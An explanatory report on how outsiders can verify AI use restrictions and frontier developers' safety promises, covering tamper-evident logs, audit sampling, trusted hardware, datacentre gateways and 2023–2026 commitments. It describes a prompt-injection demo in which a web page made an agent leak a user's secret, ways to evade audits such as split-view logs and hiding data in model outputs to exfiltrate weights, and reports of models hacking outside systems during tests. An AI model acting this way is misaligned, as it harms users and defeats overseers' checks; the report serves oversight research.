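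When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. In one investigation, Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic tells users that its research on broad patterns never analyses a specific individual or customer. This is compatible with the investigations only because they are a separate use of Clio.

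A provider can use private summaries to find where its ordinary checks are weak, improve its classifier, and then let staff read only the conversations the classifier flags, which exposes few people. Clio has already helped find such weaknesses. Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged only 31 per cent of one group of role-play conversations with sensitive themes, and had wrongly flagged harmless requests for help with job applications. This approach still misses violations that neither the summaries nor the classifier picks up.

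### What outsiders have to take on trust

The provider chooses which conversations to include, which questions to ask and which results to publish. The usage results in the 2024 Clio paper and the 2026 pilot leave out business customers, even though most workplace rules apply to those customers' staff. OpenAI's study also covered only consumer accounts, according to the United Nations University (UNU). In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic altered or removed groups of conversations that made up 3 to 4.3 per cent of each study's total. It withheld the groups that described how users got round its safeguards. This is a sensible precaution, but a regulator would particularly want to see such results.

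Differential privacy does not solve this problem, because the guarantee holds only if the provider adds the noise. Google has tried to make that checkable for AI features on people's own devices. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes running the analysis in a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-protected area of a chip that can prove which software it is running. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a later design that adds cryptography so that Google can obtain only combined results.

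These protections limit the size of the analysis. According to slides from Google for a 2026 conference, published by USENIX, the system runs a small language model on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 inputs at a time. The hardware can show that the approved program processed the data it received, but it takes separate evidence to show that the provider supplied every relevant conversation.

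## Proving that usage records are complete and were checked

Suppose a bank promises its regulator that staff do not put customer data into chatbots. To support this, it offers an outside auditor its log of the past year's prompts, about 216,000 of them. The auditor has to find out whether anyone altered the log, whether it covers all chatbot use, and whether it contains a violation. Cryptography is good at detecting alteration, and random sampling helps find violations. Completeness is the hardest to establish, because the evidence has to come from outside the log.

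### Whether anyone altered the log

A *hash function* turns any text into a short string, its hash, which works like a fingerprint. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Suppose the log has four entries:

1. Ana asks for a summary of a public report.
2. Ben pastes in a customer's complaint, including the card number.
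3. Carla asks for help with a spreadsheet.
4. Ana asks for a translation.

In a *hash chain*, each new hash covers both an entry and the hash before it. Writing H for the hash function:

- *c*₁ = H(entry 1)
- *c*₂ = H(*c*₁, entry 2)
- *c*₃ = H(*c*₂, entry 3)
- *c*₄ = H(*c*₃, entry 4)

If the bank later removes the card number from entry 2, *c*₂ changes, and so do *c*₃ and *c*₄. An auditor who already holds the original *c*₄ can recalculate the chain and see that the new *c*₄ doesn't match.

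A *Merkle tree* combines the hashes in pairs instead. If *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the hashes of the four entries, then:

- *h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂)
- *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)
- root = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, the bank gives the auditor entry 2, *h*₁ and *h*₃₄. The auditor calculates *h*₂, then *h*₁₂, then the root, and compares the result with the root on file. The auditor never needs Ana's or Carla's prompts. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof is just 3 kilobytes even for a log of 80 million events, according to *Right to History* (2026). Websites already depend on this method, because public Merkle-tree logs record the certificates that prove the sites' identity.

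Neither structure helps if the bank keeps the only copy of the final hash. It could edit entry 2, recalculate the hashes from that point on and hand over a log that looks intact. It could also drop entry 4, since the first three entries form a valid chain by themselves. Someone else therefore has to hold the final hash or the root.

An outside timestamping service can do this by signing the root together with the time. The bank sends it only the root, so the service never receives a prompt. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, adds such a timestamp to its records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for a similar purpose. It contrasts this with CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for cloud customers, whose integrity checks require trusting Amazon and so are of little use in a dispute with Amazon.

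A timestamp proves that the log existed in that form by that time, but not that its entries were true when written. The bank can also rewrite an entry before the next timestamp, so monthly timestamps give it up to a month to do so, and hourly ones give it at most an hour.

A log-keeper can also maintain two logs, each consistent, and show one to the auditor and the other to everyone else. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) call this a "split view" in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. Readers can detect it by comparing the roots they received, or by having independent witnesses compare them.

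### How many records an auditor has to read

Let *r* be the share of records that are violations. A randomly chosen record is harmless with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* of them are all harmless with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The chance that the sample contains at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

To make this chance at least 95 per cent, the auditor needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*).

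If 0.1 per cent of the records are violations, *n* is 2,995. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 250 hours.

Reviewers also miss some violations. If a reviewer recognises only a share *t* of the violations in the sample, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − *rt*)^*n*. A reviewer who misses half of them needs a sample about twice as large for the same chance of finding one.

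| Share of records that are violations | Sample size if the reviewer recognises every violation | Sample size if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

The value of *t* depends on the rule. A card number is easy to spot, but a hidden purpose may leave no trace in the text, as with the studio that ran fake dating profiles. If *t* is zero, no sample is large enough to reveal a violation.

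The size of the log hardly affects these numbers, so 2,995 records are enough for a log of 216,000 prompts or of 216 million. A clean sample suggests that violations make up less than 0.1 per cent of the log, but 0.1 per cent of the bank's log is still 216 prompts. If that log contained a single violation, a sample of 2,995 would have only a 1.4 per cent chance of including it. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the auditor would have to read 95 per cent of the log.

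The bank must also commit to the Merkle root before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise, it could alter the chosen entries before committing. The auditor then picks entry numbers at random, and the bank supplies each entry with its Merkle proof. More than 98 per cent of the prompts stay private, and the bank cannot swap a bad entry for a harmless one.

A sample of the log cannot reveal use that the bank never logged. If staff sent every forbidden prompt from their own phones, *r* is zero in the log, so the formula gives a zero chance of detection for any *n*, even if the sample is the whole log.

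### Checking prompts without reading them

A sample still exposes nearly 3,000 prompts to a stranger. A program could read them instead, inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected hardware that Google uses for its usage statistics. The bank and the auditor might proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a classifier and on the exact program that will run it, and both calculate the program's hash.
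2. The bank gives the auditor the log's Merkle root and encrypts the log.
3. The chip loads the program and signs a statement that contains the program's hash. This step is called *remote attestation*. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with the agreed one.
4. The bank sends the decryption key to the program over an encrypted connection.
5. The program decrypts the log, recalculates the root and classifies every prompt. It then signs and releases only the root, the number of prompts and the number it flagged.
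6. The auditor compares this root with the one from step 2, which shows that the program read the right log.

The program could also add differential-privacy noise to the count.

Attestation shows which software the chip loaded, but not whether the classifier is accurate or the program keeps prompts private, since software in a protected environment can still send data over the network. Reviewers have to check the code and approve each new version, because every update changes the hash. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges of such systems.

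*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes private audits inside trusted execution environments but warns that attackers can sometimes infer secrets held there from side effects such as timing and power use. Both sides must also trust the chip maker.

Shiina and colleagues measured the overhead of one part of such a system. Their system, CORDE, runs an AI agent inside a trusted execution environment. User data can leave only after a log in a second protected environment has recorded the exact content, the recipient and the reason. In one demonstration, a user told the agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. A malicious instruction on the web page made the agent send the secret to an outside address, but the agent's answer mentioned only the opening hours. The log recorded the outgoing request, so the user could discover the leak.

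In a test in which agents often call outside services, recording each disclosure this way made tasks 0.44 per cent slower. The figure covers only the logging, not any slowdown from the protected hardware. CORDE also guards against a split view by tying the agent to one log, which users can identify by its public key.

Model size is a bigger obstacle for Google. Its system runs a model with 4 billion parameters on ordinary processors, and slides published by USENIX describe speed and memory as significant challenges for models above 20 billion parameters. Graphics processors such as Nvidia's H100, which CORDE used, now offer similar protection and should make larger models practical.

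AI providers have started to offer automated checks that hide prompts from their staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's related conversations. Earlier checks under zero data retention could not do this because they processed each exchange separately. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls.

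This arrangement leaves the record with the customer, whose conduct is in question. A customer who had broken the rules could delete the worst conversations before the software compared them. The provider could detect such deletions without storing the text by keeping a hash of each conversation.

OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which uses protected hardware to isolate customers' data while the model runs. Only a small group of customers had access in late November 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). Anthropic's comparable system, announced in September, stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts directly to the customer.

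### What a zero-knowledge proof would add

A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove the need to trust the chip maker. It proves mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, and anyone can check it without seeing the calculation's private inputs. The bank could prove that the agreed classifier flags 162 prompts in the log with a given root. The auditor would not see the prompts, but the bank would still need them to produce the proof.

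The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes cryptographic methods for running generative models on private data as computationally demanding in practice, and uses trusted hardware instead. zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system from 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one machine would take about six years to prove the results for all 216,000 of the bank's prompts, or about a month for a sample of 2,995. A smaller classifier would need much less computation, and newer systems may be faster. For now, zero-knowledge proofs suit small samples and simple rules better than a whole year's log.

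### Whether the log covers everything

An auditor can test completeness by comparing the log with a second record that the restricted party does not control. If the AI provider billed the bank for 222,000 prompts and the bank's log contains 216,000, 6,000 are missing. A perfect match would show only that the log covers the bank's own account, because prompts from employees' personal accounts appear in neither record.

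A developer that runs its own models has no outside supplier to bill it for each prompt. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose creating the second record at the edge of the data centre. They have international agreements on AI in mind, under which a verifier would check what a developer does with its computers. Their gateway device would work like this:

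1. Inspectors make sure that every connection between the cluster and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway removes places where a message could hide a signal. For example, it replaces freely chosen connection numbers with random ones and releases data on a fixed schedule.
3. It calculates hashes of the data and sends only these to the verifier. The developer keeps the data.
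4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. The developer sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and checks that it produces the same hashes. The verifier never sees the data directly.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side controls. Optical splitters, passive parts that divide a beam of light, give each side a copy of the signals. The developer can therefore confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can check that nobody has tampered with them. The two sides generate the random numbers together, and each commits to its contribution before seeing the other's. This design avoids the need to prove that a capable adversary has not modified a chip, which no single technique can do reliably.

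The sampling rule applies here too. If 0.1 per cent of the developer's records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one. If the developer passed them all, that would be good evidence that the data leaving the cluster came from declared work. It would not directly prove that the cluster did nothing else, but hidden work is much less useful if its results cannot leave the cluster, and a cluster busy with declared work has little computing time to spare.

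Storage looks affordable. For a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the developer would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes of data a year. Hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

Hashes do not automatically keep the data secret, however. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and typically choose from about 200,000 of them. If the gateway hashed each token separately, the verifier could hash all 200,000 in advance and match each recorded hash to its token. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend hashing at least ten tokens together.

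The gateway is still only a design. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single connection at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits. The components are less speculative, since stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

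### What could still escape the gateway

A developer could hide data in a model's answers. Small rounding differences mean that a rerun does not always reproduce an answer exactly, so the checking facility has to tolerate some deviations. That leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

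enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the developer controls every answer. Calculations that give exactly the same result each time would close most of the gap, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software for this. Faking hardware failures would be a far slower way to send a signal, at about 1,000 bits a day.

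Some hidden work might need to send out only a short result, so a verifier would also want evidence from inside the cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes devices that would record random samples of the data entering and leaving individual chips. A verifier could also upload enough data to fill the cluster's memory and check that the cluster can return it, which would leave little room for a hidden program.

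Electricity use can also help check a data centre's records. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) frames this as a statistical test of whether the data centre is running its declared work or has replaced some of it with training. The test looks for a rhythm of roughly 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second in the total power. It needs fast measurements, because averaging the power over more than about 0.6 seconds can erase a rhythm in that range. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) works at a smaller scale, measuring the current that feeds an Nvidia H200 chip. Such measurements may show that a chip is training a model when its owner declared something else, but they can't show what the model is for.

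Cankaya and colleagues leave two larger problems to others, one of which is whether the declared work was allowed. A training run can match its declaration in every detail and still break a rule, so someone also has to judge the content.

Whether the records are complete also depends on whether the developer has computers that it did not declare. A gateway on one cluster does not record what happens on another, and some important research needs very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced around half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

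Scher puts whistleblowers at the top of a list of possible checks on secret projects. US financial regulation offers a model for rewarding them. Whistleblowers there can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and have received more than $2 billion since 2010. But a project that needs only eight chips may involve too few people for whistleblowing to work.

### What each method can show

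| Method | Use | Content | Purpose | Record completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree with an outside timestamp | Shows whether anyone changed the list of logged uses after the timestamp | Shows whether anyone changed the logged text after the timestamp | Nothing | Reveals later deletions, but not use that nobody logged |
| Random sample with a human reviewer | Covers logged use only | Finds common violations but usually misses a single one | Sometimes gives clues from context | Nothing |
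| Classifier in a trusted execution environment | Counts logged uses | Checks the whole log without showing it to the auditor | Rarely gives clues | Shows that the program read the whole log, but not that the log was complete |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Can prove a count of logged uses | Can prove a classifier's result, at high cost | Rarely gives clues | Shows that the calculation used the whole log, but not that the log was complete |
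| Comparison with a second, independent record | Reveals uses missing from the log | Helps only if both records contain the text | Nothing | Covers only the accounts or systems in both records |
| Gateway on an AI cluster (still a design) | Would record all data entering and leaving | Would let a verifier check sampled data against declared work | Nothing directly | Would cover the gateway's traffic, but not other computers |
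| Power measurement (still in research) | May distinguish training from other work | Nothing | Nothing | May reveal undeclared work, but only on the equipment it measures |

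## What frontier developers have promised and how far they kept to it

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises to the US government about their own conduct. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to test models before release, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They also agreed to protect unreleased *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

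An outsider's ability to check such a promise depends on what keeping or breaking it would leave in public view.

| Promise | What an outsider can look for | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | The document and its date | Whether the contents are true |
| Test a model before release | A test report, or confirmation from an outside tester | Tests that the company left out, and results that it ignored |
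| Protect model weights | A leak, or an outside security audit | Thefts that nobody noticed |
| Reserve computing power for safety | Statements by staff | How much the company used, and what it counted as safety |
| Not train on customer data | A customer's own text in the model's answers | Training that leaves no recognisable trace |

Promises to publish something by a deadline are the easiest to check, because outsiders can do it without access to the developer's systems. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the revised framework in August.

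A promise to test is harder to check, especially if its terms are secret. In August 2026 leading developers agreed to a voluntary framework under which they can give the US government a new model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined either condition. So if a company releases a model without a review, outsiders can't tell whether it broke its promise or the framework didn't apply.

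Customers can run a limited test of a developer's promise not to train on their data by putting an invented name and a random eight-digit number into several prompts, then asking the developer's next model for the number that goes with the name. A model not trained on the pair would produce the right number about once in 100 million attempts, so a right answer would be strong evidence that the developer trained on the prompts, provided the number had not leaked elsewhere. A wrong answer would prove little, because models don't memorise everything in their training data.

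Reserved computing power leaves no such trace outside the company. Neither do limits on internal use, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research.

### How researchers scored the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues tested all 16 signatories against the eight promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For example, the three indicators for the promise to protect weights cover cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach them.

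A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used documents they found by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. This made the comparison fairer, since each company controlled what it published, but it also meant that every score relied on the company's own account.

The average score was 54 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, and each scored at least 60 per cent.

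Companies did worst on weight security, averaging 17 per cent, or about eight of the 48 possible points across 16 companies and three indicators. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged just over half of the points available to them.

These results show what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A score of zero can mean that a company broke its promise, kept it without saying so, or published the evidence where the researchers did not find it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reason to keep its defences secret from potential thieves. Some signatories barely develop models of their own, so the promise to protect weights hardly applied to them.

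How much a zero reveals depends on how readily a company that kept the promise would publish proof. Let *k* be the chance that a company keeps a promise, and *d* the chance that a company that keeps it publishes proof. If companies that break the promise publish nothing, the chance that a silent company kept it is

*k*(1 − *d*) / [*k*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *k*)].

Suppose 80 per cent of companies keep a promise. If 90 per cent of those that keep it would publish proof, as they might for a safety report, a company that publishes none has only a 29 per cent chance of having kept its promise. If just 20 per cent would publish proof, as they might for weight security, that chance rises to 76 per cent. The poor scores on weight security are therefore weaker evidence of broken promises than equally poor scores on public reporting would be.

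A score of 1 can also mislead. It means that a company published a satisfactory account of its own conduct, which is still self-attestation. It does not show that the promise changed anything, because the company might have acted the same way without signing.

Vague wording caused some of the difficulty. Companies promised "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams, which almost any company with such a team could claim to have done. The July 2023 promises about particular models also covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, so they didn't apply to a new model that only matched OpenAI's GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. The promises were meant to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the extracts in *Pulling out highlights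 from PDF of the voluntary commitments*. Nobody set a date for companies to report what they had done.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, fit the type of company signing them, and require a public report after a set period, such as six months.

### The 2026 scorecards

The 2024 scores are out of date because every leading developer has since released new models and revised its policies. The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. An independent panel graded nine companies in six areas, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

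In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 points), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), each with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades combine technical risk assessment with factors such as governance and transparency, and do not certify how safely a model behaves in use.

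The index does not measure whether companies kept their promises either. It could give an F to a company that broke no promises because it made none, and it might give a better grade to one that broke an ambitious promise, based on its remaining work. But the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

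In 2023 the institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so it may be more critical of companies that abandon a pause commitment. Readers can still check the finding wherever a company has published both the old and new versions of its policy.

### Whether a company broke a promise or rewrote it

A company breaks a promise if it acts against the text in force at the time. If it changes the text first, it has rewritten the promise instead. That can be reasonable when circumstances change, but people who relied on the old version still lose its protection.

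OpenAI's best-known disputed promise was about computing power. In July 2023 it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over four years. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but gave no figure for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised share and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for processors.

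These accounts are good evidence that the team lacked resources, but the pledge's wording makes a breach hard to prove. Suppose OpenAI had secured 50,000 chips by July 2023. Twenty per cent could mean using 10,000 chips for all four years, which is 40,000 chip-years. It could also mean one year's use of those chips spread over four years, which is 10,000 chip-years. OpenAI could leave most of the work until the final year, or count safety research by other teams. If its total computing power grew tenfold, 20 per cent of the old amount would be 2 per cent of the new one.

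In March 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a safety report, although it had promised under the 2023 commitments to report on its significant new models. Google responded to criticism by saying that the release was experimental, and it published a short report about three weeks later. Outsiders could easily establish the delay, but not whether a model that the public was already using counted as a release, because the commitments did not define the term.

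In another dispute over wording, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its own published safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. If so, OpenAI had also broken a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "High". The Midas Project argued that this rating required additional safeguards against the model deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

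OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. In its view, the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could both hack well and work independently for long periods, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do the latter. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and explained its reading in the model's safety report. OpenAI may have always intended that reading, but a company that clarifies a rule on the day it applies it can in effect change the rule without announcing the change.

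Anthropic openly rewrote its main safety promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more powerful than its safety measures could handle. Version 3, from February 2026, removed that general commitment. Anthropic now planned to delay development only if it considered itself the leader in AI and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors carried on would not help anyone. Version 3 also added regular public reports on risk.

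Kaplan's argument has some force, since a pause by one company could leave less careful companies in the lead. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing puts it at a disadvantage. Unless the old policy already required a pause in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy without breaking a promise.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for protecting model weights about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 was the first model to which it applied that standard. The new text no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who set out to steal the weights. Anthropic disclosed the change in the policy's public list of revisions, but anyone who compared the release only with the policy in force that day would have missed that the standard had just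 become easier to meet. Companies could address this by having changes that weaken a promise take effect only after several months, so that the old text still applies to models close to release.

Until August 2025, Anthropic said it would not normally train Claude on consumers' conversations. It then asked consumers to choose whether to allow training, with the switch already turned on, and said the data would help make its models safer and more capable. The terms for business customers did not change.

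US regulators have punished some companies for breaking promises of this kind. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused the photo app Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. The settlement required the company to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. Breaking a voluntary promise to customers can therefore lead to a penalty, but only if the regulator finds out.

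### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The newest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and which has no penalty attached. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI. The chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang) also signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

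*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as one page of commitments and one page of signatures. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) reproduces much of the text and gives the accord's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agrees to four layers of "controls and audits".

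| Layer | What the company agrees to do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Staff who run the controls |
| Internal checking | Empower a team to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Other staff |
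| Outside audit | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | An outside organisation |
| Board oversight | Have an independent board committee receive reports from all of these groups and ensure that the company fixes problems | Directors |

The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems during tests. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". According to the text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time, and the companies are committed to them either way. Until the measures become law, a company that ignores the accord risks its reputation but not a fine, whereas some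 state laws on frontier AI allow fines.

The outside audit is the most valuable of the four layers because the auditor does not work for the developer. Its weakness is that the auditor only has to determine whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the developer decides what is intended. If a company designs a monitor to review one in every 1,000 of its models' actions, and the monitor does so, the control is operating as intended even though nearly all actions go unreviewed. In a stricter audit, the auditor would also assess whether the controls are good enough for the risk.

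The accord also falls short of Zhao's requirements for a checkable claim, which include a defined period, agreed records and a rule for deciding. The published accounts of the text mention no start date, no test of an auditor's independence, no duty to publish the auditor's findings and no consequence for failing an audit. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to meet regularly and set standards. This could fill some of these gaps, but the companies would then be writing the standards that auditors use to judge them.

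Internal safety checks depend on executives heeding the warnings they receive. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that received such warnings directly could overrule the executives, but outsiders would learn of the dispute only if someone disclosed it.

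Outsiders can check two parts of the accord fairly easily. A company can name its auditor and the members of its board committee without revealing anything sensitive, so it would have little excuse for refusing. If a model breaks into another organisation's systems, the victim may have its own logs of the intrusion, which the developer cannot edit or withhold.

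## Outside checks on frontier developers

When a developer names its auditor, outsiders learn only that it has one. They can learn about conduct inside the company in three main ways: the developer can publish reports, an auditor can examine the developer's systems and records, or *embedded evaluators* (independent assessors with roughly an employee's access) can work alongside its staff.

| Form of check | What outsiders see | Who selects it | What happens after a bad finding |
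|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A report that the developer wrote | The developer chooses the contents, above any legal minimum | The developer decides whether to publish it and what to fix, unless a law applies |
| Audit | The auditor's conclusion, often with a redacted report | Usually the developer hires the auditor | The auditor can publish an unfavourable conclusion if the contract allows it |
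| Embedded evaluation | The evaluators' reports, less any redactions | So far, the developer invites the evaluators | The evaluators can warn senior staff and, if the terms allow, the board and the public |

### What developers could publish about internal use

These checks matter most for *internal use*, a developer's use of its own AI models in its research and operations. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones and wider permissions, such as the ability to start training runs. Customers and researchers may notice a fault in a public model, but nobody outside the company can notice the same fault in an internal one.

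Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose questions that developers should answer. Several of them bear directly on use restrictions:

- Which tasks do internal models perform, such as writing code, producing training data or testing other models?
- Do they usually work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human guidance?
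- What share of the changes to the systems that train frontier models does a human expert review, and how?
- Roughly how many employees can use the models, and how senior are they?
- Which uses does the company prohibit?

Developers would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Reports tied to model releases would miss work that never leads to a release.

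The main objection is that the answers could give away trade secrets. A list of tasks might show competitors how a company organises its research, and learning of a sudden shift of computing power to internal models might prompt them to speed up their own work. Details of safeguards could also help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries, delaying the release of the most sensitive facts, and giving the details only to regulators or trusted evaluators.

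A summary would protect most secrets, but it can hide important details. If a developer makes 1,000 changes to its training systems and reports that experts review 80 per cent of them, the 200 unreviewed changes could all be spelling corrections, or they could include every change to how the next model is rewarded. The developer could report a separate figure for high-risk changes without revealing what any of them did.

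A company that has to publish the weaknesses it finds risks its reputation, so it has a reason not to look for them. Confidential reports to a regulator reduce this problem, but the public then has to rely on the regulator to act.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written claim can be used against them later. That argument holds only if false claims are likely to be discovered. A false figure for human review could stay hidden for years unless an employee, an investigator or an evaluator compared it with the company's records.

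### How four sets of rules can miss internal models

Kwon and Casper examined three sets of rules and one US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. Senators had introduced the bill in September 2025.

| Rules | How they treat a model used only inside the company | What the authorities could miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Probably cover it once the company puts it to operational use, but exempt systems built solely for scientific research | Detailed test results, because the full model report is due only when a model goes on the market |
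| California's SB 53 | Requires large developers to assess risks from internal use and send the state confidential quarterly summaries | The evidence behind the summaries, and developers that the state has not identified |
| New York's RAISE Act | Has similar duties, and requires large developers to register | The evidence behind the summaries, and the individual models that a registered developer uses |
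| Federal bill | Would let the government request code, training data and weights, but would penalise only release outside the company | Any internal model whose developer the government did not know to ask |

The two state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or the importance of the work. A developer could therefore expand its internal use gradually without ever recognising it as extensive.

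Gradual change also undermines periodic reports. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further every day in February and connect it to more tools. Each change could look minor, even if the model was far more capable by March. Under the EU code and both state laws, the developer largely decides which changes are important enough to trigger an update.

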